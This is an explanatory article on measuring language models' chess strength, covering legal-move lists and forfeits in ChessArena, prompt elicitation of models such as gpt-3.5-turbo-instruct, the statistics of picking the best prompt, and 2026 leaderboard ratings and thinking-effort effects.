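*ChessArena*, which appeared at the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, covers more than 800 games and 13 language models from 2025 or earlier. Each entry on its leaderboard is a model in one of four modes, with or without the legal-move list. Bullet gives the FEN and allows no written working, while Blindfold gives only the moves. Blitz gives the FEN and lets an ordinary model write out its working, and Standard is the equivalent for reasoning models. The ratings use Glicko, the predecessor of Glicko-2, and need roughly 30 games to be reliable.

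Most entries are for models that were given the list, because most of the models couldn't play effectively without it. Several were tested both with and without it, and the table shows their results with the list first. Doubao is ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking.

| Model and mode | Rating | Unreadable replies | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Standard | 1819 / 1616 | 31.8% / 38.5% | 0.5% / 9.2% |
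| Doubao, Standard | 1830 / 1743 | 2.1% / 16.9% | 0.3% / 8.7% |
| Doubao, Blindfold | 1687 / 1276 | 1.0% / 2.8% | 1.3% / 39.2% |
| GPT-4.1, Blitz | 1686 / 1623 | 5.0% / 9.8% | 1.6% / 18.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Blindfold | 1699 / 1237 | 0.7% / 2.8% | 3.7% / 34.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Blindfold | 1625 / 1588 | 0.1% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Blitz | 1553 / 1482 | 0.5% / 1.4% | 0.5% / 40.8% |

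Having the list adds 37 to 462 rating points in these pairs, though the largest gain is based on only eight games without it. The list also affects how models rank against each other, since Gemini is 133 points ahead of GPT-4.1 in Blitz when both have it and 7 points behind when neither does, which is a tie given the margins of error.

In *ChessArena*, 31% of games ended in a forfeit, 25% in checkmate and the rest in draws. All 48 games that DeepSeek-V3 played without the list ended with one side forfeiting. Its rating of 1482 therefore measures how long it could avoid forfeiting compared with its opponents, and hardly measures its skill in attacks or endgames. The random mover benefited from forfeits because it never plays an illegal move. It won 91 of its 284 games, 87 of them by forfeit, and its rating of 1524 placed it above 13 of the other 36 entries.

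Playing without the list in Standard mode, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating of any language model, 1948, even though 51.1% of its replies were unreadable and another 1.6% were illegal. It lost 13 of its 28 games, six of them by forfeit, so format failures almost certainly lowered its rating. These failures don't seem to reflect how well it understands chess, because when *ChessArena* gave o3 1,000 separate positions in the same mode, also without the list, 98% of its moves were legal. It is unclear why so many replies were unreadable. Some may have hit the limit of 16,384 tokens before reaching a move, but only 7.4% of o3's replies were unreadable in Blindfold, which should need at least as much working.

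A retry fixes a format failure more easily than a misread position. If o3's attempts were independent, it would have failed six times in a row (the first attempt plus five retries) in about nine of its 28 games, roughly in line with the six it forfeited. GPT-4.1 in Blitz without the list had a much lower failure rate, 28%, and most of its failures were illegal moves. If its attempts were independent, it would have forfeited about one of its 106 games, but it forfeited 34.

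Maia-1100 won all 44 of its games against language models, 40 of them by checkmate, so forfeits don't explain the result. It played seven models, four or eight games each, including eight against o3. On the full leaderboard Maia has a rating of 2220, 272 points above o3. (The lower *ChessArena* figures in the previous section's table come from a separate list that counts only games against Maia.) These models are from 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since earned a higher rating than Maia-1100 in another pool.

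### Does legality belong in playing strength?

The argument for counting illegal moves is that the rules define chess. A person who regularly moved a rook through a pawn would have a very low rating, however good their other moves were. FIDE even gives the same penalty as for an illegal move to a player who presses the clock without moving or castles with two hands, though neither mistake has anything to do with understanding the position. Illegal moves can also be useful evidence that a model has lost track of the position. A model given only the FEN or the moves so far has to track the pieces to play legally for long, and a scaffold that forgives illegal moves can hide its failure to do so. In another *ChessArena* test, models had to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. o3's lists were about 98% accurate, but only 14% of the moves listed by Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba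 model, were right.

That evidence mostly disappears once the prompt includes the list of legal moves, since the model can play legally by copying. Illegal moves then suggest trouble following instructions. Yao and colleagues attribute illegal moves to the complexity of the game, but half of the 14 models they tested made them more often per turn in tic-tac-toe than in chess. Meta's Llama 3 70B made 0.406 illegal moves per turn in tic-tac-toe and 0.045 in chess, with a list of legal moves in both. Complexity is unlikely to explain its illegal moves in tic-tac-toe, where the rules are simple.

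The argument against counting illegal moves is that they can outweigh everything else a rating measures. In *SPIN-Bench*'s chess ratings, the four models that lost more than a third of their games through illegal moves took the bottom four places, with ratings from 243 to 842. Every other model is rated above 1000. We can't tell from these ratings whether those four would have chosen worse legal moves than the rest. Stronger models can have the same problem. Without the list of legal moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 games on *ChessArena*, 11 by forfeit and one by checkmate.

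On the 1,000 *ChessArena* positions, GPT-4.1 did either slightly better or much worse without the list of legal moves, depending on how illegal moves are scored. In Blitz mode with the list, 97.5% of its moves were legal, and it picked one of Stockfish's top three moves 25.9% of the time. Without the list, only 71.6% were legal, but it picked a top-three move 29.3% of the time. *ChessArena* also measures how much a chosen move improves the chance of winning over the average legal move, counting an illegal move as a zero chance. By that measure, GPT-4.1 scored +20.5% with the list and +6.2% without it.

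*ChessArena* suggests that good moves drop because models given a list of legal moves tend to answer without analysing the position. In its example, Qwen3-235B, a larger Alibaba model, immediately plays `e4e5` with the list, but without it works through the position and plays `f1c4`, which *ChessArena* considers better. The example is weak because the normal move is to recapture a pawn on d4, which the model missed both times. Across the 1,000 positions, about 28% of Qwen3-235B's legal moves were top-three moves with the list and 26% without it, so its results show no sign of the effect. GPT-4.1 fits the explanation better, since it solved 7.2% of *ChessArena*'s puzzles with the list and 15.9% without it. The list apparently hurts some models' choices and helps others', so it isn't a neutral way of removing illegal moves from the test.

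Counting only legal moves doesn't settle the question either. Among GPT-4.1's legal moves, 27% were top-three moves when it had the list and 41% when it didn't. But the 41% figure leaves out every position where the model gave an illegal move, and those positions may have been the hardest.

An illegal move by a model working from the position or the move history is a chess mistake and should count against the model's strength, but an unreadable reply usually isn't a chess mistake. Evaluators should report two numbers: how often the model's first attempt is legal, with unreadable replies counted separately, and how well it plays when forfeits are rare. They should also state the forfeit rule, how many games ended by forfeit, and whether the model was given a list of legal moves. For o3 on *ChessArena*, they would report its 1948 rating along with the 51.1% of replies that were unreadable,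 the 1.6% that were illegal, and the six forfeits in 28 games. Readers could then see that, apart from the opponent Maia, o3's main problem in those games was writing its moves in a readable form.

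## How much does the wording of the prompt change the play?

A better prompt might have reduced o3's unreadable replies, but prompts can also change how well a model plays. In 2023, OpenAI's chat models often gave illegal moves when asked to play chess in ordinary conversation, but another of the company's models played like a good club player when given a half-finished game record to continue.

### The model that continued game records

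The other model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. It is a completion model, meaning it continues the text it is given. A chat model such as GPT-4 also continues text, but OpenAI trained it to treat the text as a conversation and write the next reply.

Slatton (2023) tried to get GPT-4 to play at about 1000 Elo using long prompts, descriptions of the board and requests for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine searching to a depth of one, and he reported on Twitter that GPT couldn't play chess. He then gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a prompt that imitated the record of a grandmaster game. The model beat Stockfish level 4, which he put at 1700 Elo, lost respectably to level 5 (2000), and never attempted an illegal move.

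*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) gives a prompt of this kind. It began with a PGN header that named Garry Kasparov as White and Magnus Carlsen as Black, gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800, and recorded the result as a draw. The moves so far followed the header. When the model played Black and its opponent opened with the king's pawn, the text ended at `1. e4`, and the model continued with `e5`. Carlini's program then added White's next move to the record, sent the whole text again, and took the continuation as Black's reply. The model made no illegal moves over at least a few thousand moves, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against Carlini without making several.

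The model came closest to making an illegal move because the prompt lacked a space. Carlini's colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as `O-O`, and the model continued with `-O`, turning the move into queenside castling. Carlini had deliberately left out the space after the last move because the model's tokens usually start with a space, so ending the prompt with one disrupts its predictions. He added a space for this case only.

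*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) estimated the model's rating at about 1750 after hundreds of games with different models, prompts and engines. That rating comes from Acher's own games against engines, so it can't be compared with the ratings in a 2026 table such as chessbenchllm unless the model also plays that table's anchors.

The model's strength was also uneven. A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 forum post, estimated his own rating in the 1900s and lost more blitz games than he won against a website that ran the model. When he chose an unusual opening and kept the position closed, the model seemed to him no better than the older chat models.

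### Getting a chat model to play

The same post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT-3.5 played much better with a specific prompt. Its author told the model that it was a grandmaster playing Black, asked for the next move with no commentary, and pasted in the full record of the game before every move. With this prompt, the model checkmated the weakest Stockfish level on move 22. Against the next level, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it tried to capture its own queen on move 33. In ordinary conversation, without the prompt, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another.

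This is only a handful of games, and the two prompt styles differed in several ways, so we can't tell whether the role, the ban on commentary or the repeated record made the difference. The author guessed that it was the record. GPT-4's play depended much less on the prompt. In a game played through chat, it checkmated the author on move 24 but didn't recognise that the game was over.

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight ran a broader comparison in which 13 models played Stockfish at its lowest setting. Each model got the same prompt, which, according to Hackaday's summary, told it that it was a chess grandmaster and should choose its next move, using standard notation. Dataconomy (2024) reports that Meta's small llama-3.2-3b lost all 50 of its games. Much larger models, including llama-3.1-70b and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b, did little better. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, by then more than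 a year old, did much better.

Dynomight used a grammar that restricted the open models to legal moves, so they lost those games by choosing bad ones. But some of them were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. A commenter in *Rauno's Shortform*, a forum thread about the results, pointed out that evaluators normally give such models a text to continue instead of an instruction. The test might therefore have understated their chess ability, for the same reason that conversation understated ChatGPT-3.5's.

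Dynomight then went looking for a prompt that would get better play out of a chat model. This kind of search, for the prompt or setup that brings out a model's best performance, is called elicitation. According to Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, it brought OpenAI's GPT-4o almost up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two changes helped most:

- Dynomight put three worked examples in the prompt, each with a sample input and a valid move as the answer.
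- The prompt had GPT-4o repeat all the earlier moves of the game before adding its own.

In one game from 19 November 2024, recorded on Lichess, GPT-4o played White using both tricks and beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. One game isn't enough to rank the two models, but the result is much better than GPT-4o's results with the original query.

### Why a game record helps

Dynomight's first post offered four possible explanations. Large base models might be able to play chess until instruction training ruins that ability. OpenAI might have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games. Differences in network design might matter. Chess data might compete with other kinds of data during training.

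The first explanation does not easily account for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Dynomight also found no comparable gap between the base and chat versions of other companies' models.

Willison points to a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data (the text a model learns from before any tuning) included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. This would help explain why, as of late 2024, no other company's model had played chess at all well. But GPT-4 had played terribly for Slatton, so having the games in the training data wasn't enough to make a model play well.

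If no hidden engine is involved, the explanation that fits best is that the model has learned from its training data to predict the next move in a game record, so it plays well when the text so far looks like one. When a chat model such as GPT-4o repeats the moves before answering, its reply becomes a game record, and the natural continuation is a good move.

In a test that supports this account, Carlini gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct puzzles from real Lichess games, along with the moves that led to them. For each puzzle, he also used a program to construct a different legal game that reached the same position through absurd moves, such as giving away the queen to a pawn. The model did only about half as well with the absurd history, though the two versions would be the same puzzle for a chess engine.

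Carlini saw two possible reasons. The absurd moves may have made the game resemble one between weak players, so the model predicted a weak player's move. Or the strange history may have kept the model from tracking the pieces correctly. The first reason fits another of his examples, in which White plays the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on move 2. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is a terrible move but a common one, because players who face the Bongcloud often copy it as a joke.

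Further training doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on format. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, another forum post, reports that after extra chess training under two families of prompt formats, GPT-3.5 still played at dramatically different levels under each. More training might have closed the gap, and GPT-3.5 could be an unusual case if its earlier training included a huge number of games in one notation.

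### Position format, role and explanations

The best way to show a model the position depends on what it was trained on. In the 2023 forum post, ChatGPT-3.5 made its first illegal move on move 7 when using FEN, and it also did badly with a board drawn in chess symbols. FEN should have been easier, since the model doesn't have to replay the game to work out the position. The author attributed the poor result to a lack of FENs in the model's training data.

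The way a model splits text into tokens can also cause problems. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained a small Llama model from Meta, with 1.3 billion parameters, to choose moves from FEN. Training failed at first with the model's normal vocabulary, which merged letters such as `pk`, a pawn next to a king, into a single token. It worked after they made the model read one character at a time and wrote empty squares as dots, so that `r1bqk2r` became `r.bqk..r`.

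Before that training, Junkin and Nathanson had tried more than a dozen prompts on the Llama model and an even smaller one, Pythia, and they published the best six. All six supplied the FEN and the legal moves. The first called the model a chess grandmaster and asked for the best move. The second opened with a header like a game record's, naming Magnus Carlsen as White and Stockfish as Black. The third also used the grandmaster role and warned in capitals against playing any move not on the list. The fourth described a competitive game under analysis, the fifth had little besides the position and the list, and the sixth called the model a world-class chess engine. They found that the grandmaster role, combined with a restriction to the listed moves, worked best.

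This is weak evidence that calling a model a grandmaster makes it play better. The six prompts differ in more than the role, so it isn't clear how much the role itself contributed. Also, before its chess training, the Llama model found Stockfish's best move about 0.6% of the time, while picking at random from 30 legal moves would find it about 3% of the time. A model at that level is mostly failing to produce a usable move, and the winning prompt may only have made it copy from the list more often. Training raised the figure to about 58%, a much larger improvement than any change of wording produced.

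Asking for an explanation can affect the move only if the explanation comes first, because a model chooses its move based on the text before it. An explanation written afterward can't change the move, and may justify one the model picked for other reasons. Asking for analysis first doesn't reliably help, though. Slatton's requests for step-by-step reasoning didn't fix GPT-4's poor play, and for a model whose skill lies in continuing game records, a paragraph of commentary makes the text look less like a record. This wording matters less with a reasoning model, which works through the position before answering anyway.

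### Letting a program write the prompt

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent test, used six programs to search for better prompts for eight models. It used 1,118 Lichess puzzles, half for the search and half for the final test. The puzzles took one to five moves to solve and had ratings from 400 to 2,800. For every move, the model got the FEN, the side to move and a list of legal moves, and it had to find the whole solution to get credit.

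Every search began with the same plain instruction, to solve the puzzle by finding the single best move. The programs BFS and BRS only added worked examples that the model had already solved, while COPRO only rewrote the instruction. MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA could do both, and GEPA and SIMBA also used written feedback on the model's failures. Programs that needed a language model to propose changes used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers ran each search three times and averaged the results.

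The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The last two columns show the best and worst averages among the programs that found a new prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | Best search | Worst search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
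| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | 23.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | 28.9 |

(Jev doesn't write text. It only picks from the legal moves.)

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained 7.6 percentage points, or about 42 of the 559 test puzzles. Its winning prompts averaged 930 characters, of which 78% were examples and the rest chess advice, and they assigned no role. GEPA's prompts were two to four times as long and included a role and formatting instructions, but they changed too much else to show whether the role helped.

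None of the searches raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and worked examples lowered it by 8.5 points. With the plain prompt, Luna already wrote about 1,500 tokens per move, compared with 14 for Flash Lite. Perhaps examples that went straight to an answer led Luna to write less before answering. Comparing how much it wrote under each prompt would test this.

Four of the eight models had at least one statistically significant gain. With so many comparisons, some gains could appear significant by chance, and the researchers didn't correct for this. But 14 of the 43 combinations of model and program that produced a new prompt showed a significant gain, and chance alone would account for about two. So some of the gains are real, though most are small. DeepSeek's largest, for example, was ten puzzles.

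The gains on puzzles didn't clearly carry over to play. Lesort and colleagues had the three strongest models with a significant gain play up to ten moves against Stockfish, three times from each of ten starting positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models, but the changes were well within the noise.

That average is a crude measure, however. For DeepSeek it was over 4,500 hundredths of a pawn, more than all of one side's pieces and pawns are worth at the start of a game, presumably because a few moves that allowed checkmate counted as enormous losses. With the better prompts, DeepSeek's median loss fell from 47 to 33 hundredths of a pawn and Qwen's from 71 to 48. Qwen was checkmated in 9 of 30 games instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The better prompts may have helped a little,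 but 30 short games per model are too few to tell.

### One prompt for everyone, or the best for each?

With the plain prompt, Luna's puzzle solve rate is 5.4 percentage points higher than Flash Lite's. When each model gets the best prompt anyone found for it, Flash Lite leads by about two points. An evaluator ranking the two has to choose between these comparisons.

Any single prompt will suit some models better than others. Dynomight used the same query for all 13 models, and it badly understated how well GPT-4o could play. A fixed prompt does give every model the same test, and it keeps anyone from tuning the result. It also takes less work and is closer to what an ordinary user would type.

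A fixed prompt is especially unfair if the evaluator developed it on one of the models being compared. Lesort and colleagues tried each model's best prompt on the other models. Results improved in 31 of the 49 pairings and declined in 16. The prompt selected for Flash Lite made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt selected for Jev, one of the weakest models in the study, helped all seven others. It raised DeepSeek to 17.6%, higher than any prompt found by searching on DeepSeek itself.

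Using the best prompt for each model gives a better idea of what the models can do, and it's the only sensible basis for claiming that a model *can't* do something. Slatton's first verdict on GPT shows how wrong such a claim can otherwise be. But a score from the best prompt also depends on how hard the testers searched for that prompt. A model tested with 50 prompts has an advantage over one tested with five, and a company testing its own model has a strong incentive to keep trying.

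I would report both the score with a plain fixed prompt and the score after a prompt search that gives every model the same number of attempts.

### Picking the luckiest prompt

Searching for the best prompt also creates a statistical problem. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts that are in fact equally good, so that the model would score 50% with any of them in the long run. Each prompt gets 30 decisive games, meaning games with no draws. The standard error of each score is √(0.25/30), or about 0.091. The highest of ten such scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

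`0.50 + 1.54 × 0.091 = 0.64`

Elo's formula converts a score of 64% into a lead of 100 points. The evaluator would report that careful prompting had made the model 100 points stronger, even though the choice of prompt had made no difference.

An ordinary significance test on the best prompt doesn't account for how many prompts were tried. A single prompt with a true score of 50% has about a 5% chance of winning 20 or more of its 30 games, so 20 wins looks like a real improvement. With ten such prompts, the chance that at least one wins 20 or more is about 40%.

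The size of the error depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries and how many games each one gets. These are the average spurious gains, in rating points, when every prompt has a true score of 50%:

| Prompts tried | 30 games each | 100 games each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 54 |
| 100 | 172 | 89 |

The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of games and base its reported score and the final rating only on another. In the example, the evaluator would play 30 new games with the prompt that scored 64% and, on average, get 50%. If the model and the engine don't vary their play, the new games also need different openings.

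Dynomight's improvement with GPT-4o is probably real. Picking the best of several prompts can exaggerate an improvement, but a model that truly loses almost every game wouldn't look as strong as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by chance after only ten prompts. Measuring the exact size of the improvement would require new games.

Lesort and colleagues applied the remedy in their main experiment by running the programs' searches on one half of the puzzles and taking the scores from the other half. They reintroduced a little of the error by reporting the best of six programs for each model. This hardly matters for Flash Lite, because four of the six programs produced gains of at least six points, but only one produced a significant gain for DeepSeek.

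Their test of how prompts transfer between models is less rigorous. For each model, they picked the prompt with the highest score in any single run on the test puzzles, then measured its effect on the same puzzles. They ran each chosen prompt three more times, which removes the luck of one good run, but the prompt may still happen to suit those 559 puzzles. A fresh set from Lichess would have settled that easily.

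The same error arises with any setting an evaluator chooses by looking at the results, including the board format and the number of retries. Someone who tries five prompts with each of two board formats has tried ten setups, even if the published method describes only the one that scored best.

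## How strong are current models without tools, and what does longer thinking add?

The best result from many prompts is partly due to luck, and so is the top rating on a leaderboard. On 15 November 2026, chessbenchllm had 136 entries for language models, because it rates each thinking-effort setting separately. The top entry is probably strong, but luck probably raised its rating too.

### The standings in November 2026

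Here are some of the highest ratings on that date, including the best entry from each of several companies. In the published setup, the models have no tools.

| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | $3.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 | $1.13 |
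| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | $2.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | at least $1.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July version), high | 1584 | 1346–1822 | 13 | $0.24 |
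| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1445 | 1331–1558 | 65 | $0.36 |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 247 points. The uncertainty of that gap combines the two rating deviations, which are 105 and 51:

`√(105² + 51²) = 117`

The gap is 2.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the two were equally strong. But that calculation assumes we chose the two entries before seeing the results, and we chose Carbon because it came first, so I think it's only decent evidence that Carbon is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort and Astra at high effort, the two most heavily tested entries near the top, are 41 points apart with a standard error of 77, so we can't tell which is better.

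The evidence that Google is ahead overall is somewhat stronger. The nine highest entries all belong to Google and come from five different models, though several have played only a handful of games. The intervals also support ranking Carbon, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon and Astra above Maia-1900, the anchor fixed at 1816, and Astra well above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 can hardly be placed, since its interval runs from about the level of Maia-1100 to above Astra's rating.

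In human terms, chessbenchllm's rough conversion gives Carbon a FIDE rating of about 2132 and Astra about 1763.

Some leaderboard entries deserve little trust. Carbon at high effort is rated 2101 after one game, which it lost. New players are supposed to start at 1500, and a loss can't explain the higher rating. Perhaps the leaderboard started this entry from the model's ratings at other settings, but its published method doesn't mention that.

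Acher estimated the rating of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the 2023 model that continues game records, at about 1750. It is rated 1643 in chessbenchllm's pool, statistically tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out nearly three years later and costs at least 30 times as much per game.

Google models also led other rankings from earlier in 2026. In April, Doroshenko (2026) listed the leaders of a separate AI Chess Leaderboard in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That leaderboard has one table for reasoning and another for "continuation". Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning table of 265 models with 1869, and Gemini 3 Pro led the continuation table of 214 models with 1810. A Google model also led Kaggle's chess leaderboard.

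### Kaggle's exhibition and its league

Kaggle publicly launched Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other, with a knockout chess tournament in August 2025. The eight entrants were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They played four-game matches.

SiliconANGLE's *Google's Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025) describes fairly strict rules for the tournament. Models received the game as text, with no tools and no list of legal moves. They had up to 60 minutes per move and three retries after an illegal move, and they lost the game if all three retries failed.

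All four matches on the first day ended 4–0. Kimi K2 lost every game to o3 within eight moves, each time because it failed to make a legal move in four straight attempts. According to *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), Kimi K2 played well while following known openings, but after that it sometimes had the pieces in the right places but got their moves wrong, and sometimes had the position wrong altogether. Gemini 2.5 Pro's match with Claude was the only one in which more games ended in checkmate than in forfeits. In one game, Gemini was ahead by 32 points of material (a queen is worth nine) and still left pieces where Claude could take them for free.

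Grok 4 looked strongest on the first day of the tournament, mainly because it took undefended pieces. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that it then lost the final 4–0 to o3, repeatedly giving away its queen. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated Grok's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*.

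Kaggle bases its leaderboard on a league in which every model plays every other, mostly without an audience, rather than on the knockout. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised over a hundred matches per pair, and the first list had at least 40 per pair. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) lists o3 first with an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 second at 1395.

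Each model played 40 games against each of seven opponents, for a total of 280. By the Fisher information formula, the margin is about ±41 points if the games are evenly matched, and wider if they are lopsided. The 291-point gap between o3 and Grok is therefore real within this pool. But games between models only determine the gaps between their ratings, not how those ratings compare with human ones. Carlsen's guesses were about 500 to 600 points lower, which could be because the scales differ.

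The rating gap also makes the result of the final less surprising. A player rated 291 points higher should score 84% per game and, ignoring draws, would win four in a row about half the time.

Low Kaggle ratings were often due to illegal moves. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Kaggle competition to illegal moves. Models had four attempts at each move, so occasional illegal attempts would almost never lose a game. The high share of losses is therefore more evidence that illegal attempts cluster together.

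By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had become the two highest-rated models, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes both models and helped set up the arena, so readers may want independent confirmation. chessbenchllm provides some, since both models at their best settings are far ahead there of everything other companies had released by then, except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct.

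### One game against a 1900-rated human

All of these ratings come from games between machines. The main source of games against a person is the 1900-rated player on Manifold who forbids tools and counts three illegal moves as a loss. He also posts games on the forum LessWrong, as anaguma. He always plays White. If a model's position seems hopeless, roughly equivalent to being a rook down with no compensation, he shows it to a friend and claims the win if the friend agrees.

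He beat eight models in games posted between late 2025 and spring 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.5 lasted 30 moves before checkmate.
- GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both played the opening badly.
- GPT-5.4 made a mistake on move 8, never recovered, and was mated on move 22.
- Meta's Muse Spark was the first model to lose to him by illegal moves. It kept trying to recapture on a square after he had told it that the move was illegal.
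- Claude Opus 4.7 played well until it blundered a bishop on move 15.
- GPT-5.5 lost on move 27.
- DeepSeek-V4 blundered a piece on move 11, and he thought it much weaker than the previous two.

The GPT-5.5 game was the closest of the recent ones. GPT-5.5 gave up a pawn on move 8 and then seemed to have lost a piece, but it found a tactical trick on move 16, and anaguma missed the best answer. GPT-5.5 then had one chance to trade into an endgame a pawn ahead, which anaguma wasn't sure he could have drawn, but it captured the wrong rook and lost a piece.

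A single game is very weak evidence of a model's strength. A model as strong as anaguma would lose about half the time (ignoring draws), and a model 400 points weaker would lose about 91% of the time, so one loss favours the weaker rating by less than two to one. Eight straight losses are stronger evidence, because the chance of them would be under 5% if a typical model in the group were rated above about 1760 on his scale.

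A win would also be weak evidence. A model rated 1500 should beat him about one time in eleven. If he played ten such models once each, the chance that at least one won would be about 60%, so the market's questions about whether "any model" will beat him could resolve to yes through luck.

The moves in this game are more informative than the result. GPT-5.5 got chances against a 1900-rated player that a random mover wouldn't get, yet its ratings on chessbenchllm when it's allowed to think are between 378 and 523, about the same as the random player's. This is one game, and anaguma thought both sides played poorly, but it supports the suspicion, already raised by GPT-5.5's illegal moves on chessbenchllm, that something about the benchmark's setup makes the model play below its strength.

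None of the eight was a Gemini model. In April 2026, bettors gave Gemini 4 a 27% chance against him and GPT-6 a 20% chance. If chessbenchllm's FIDE conversion is right, Carbon should score about 79%, so a few games between them would help check the conversion.

### Turning up the thinking

Most of the leading entries are reasoning models at medium or high effort, and Kolasani and colleagues' games also clearly separated models that reason at length from models that don't. Comparing different models can't show that the reasoning is responsible, since the newer ones differ in other ways. Changing the reasoning effort on a single model is more convincing. On chessbenchllm, GPT-5.1 goes from 487 without thinking to 1430 at high effort, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 175 to 1010.

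Above the lowest settings, the pattern gets messy:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1758 | 2025 | 2124 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1864 | 1996 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 472 | 567 | 506 | 1250 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 457 | 307 | 735 | 1585 |
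| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

Gemini 3 Pro gains 1,340 points from one step up in thinking level, a difference of nearly 13 standard errors that luck can't explain. GPT-5.6 Sol improves by 362 points from low to high, which is probably a real gain (2.8 standard errors), but the differences between its top three settings are within the noise. Terra and Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6, gain little or nothing until the last step, then jump by 744 and 850 points. GPT-5.5 gains 420 points, from 103 to 523, when thinking is turned on, but shows no gain from thinking longer.

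Part of the explanation is that the names of the effort settings are a poor guide to how much a model thinks. Gemini 3 Pro costs about eight times as much per game at high effort as at medium, so moving up one setting greatly increased the amount of thinking. At medium, Gemini 3 Flash costs nearly five times as much per game as Gemini 3 Pro, even though Flash is from Google's cheaper line. Game length also affects these costs, but it would have to vary enormously to account for the difference.

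The size of the biggest jumps is also uncertain, because chessbenchllm has no anchors between 400 and 1628. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Luna all start in or below that gap and end near or above the top of it. All three clearly improved, but the 1,340-point jump could easily be several hundred points too high or too low.

Longer thinking might help Gemini 3 Pro mostly by preventing illegal moves. Its first attempts were legal 95.2% of the time at medium effort and 99.7% at high. At medium it won 25 games and lost nine. If all nine losses were forfeits, its rating at that setting reflected only how well it avoided illegal moves, but the leaderboard's table doesn't show how those games ended. Luna and Sol apparently gained by choosing better moves, since their legal rates barely changed. Luna's was 98.4% at high effort and 98.5% at extra high, and Sol's stayed between 98.7% and 99.0% at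 every setting.

GPT-5.5 is harder to explain. It wasn't ignoring the setting, because its recorded cost went from at least $0.50 a game at low effort to at least $4.20 at extra high. There are several possible reasons, none of them tested on this model:

- Its longer analyses may contain more mistakes about where the pieces are.
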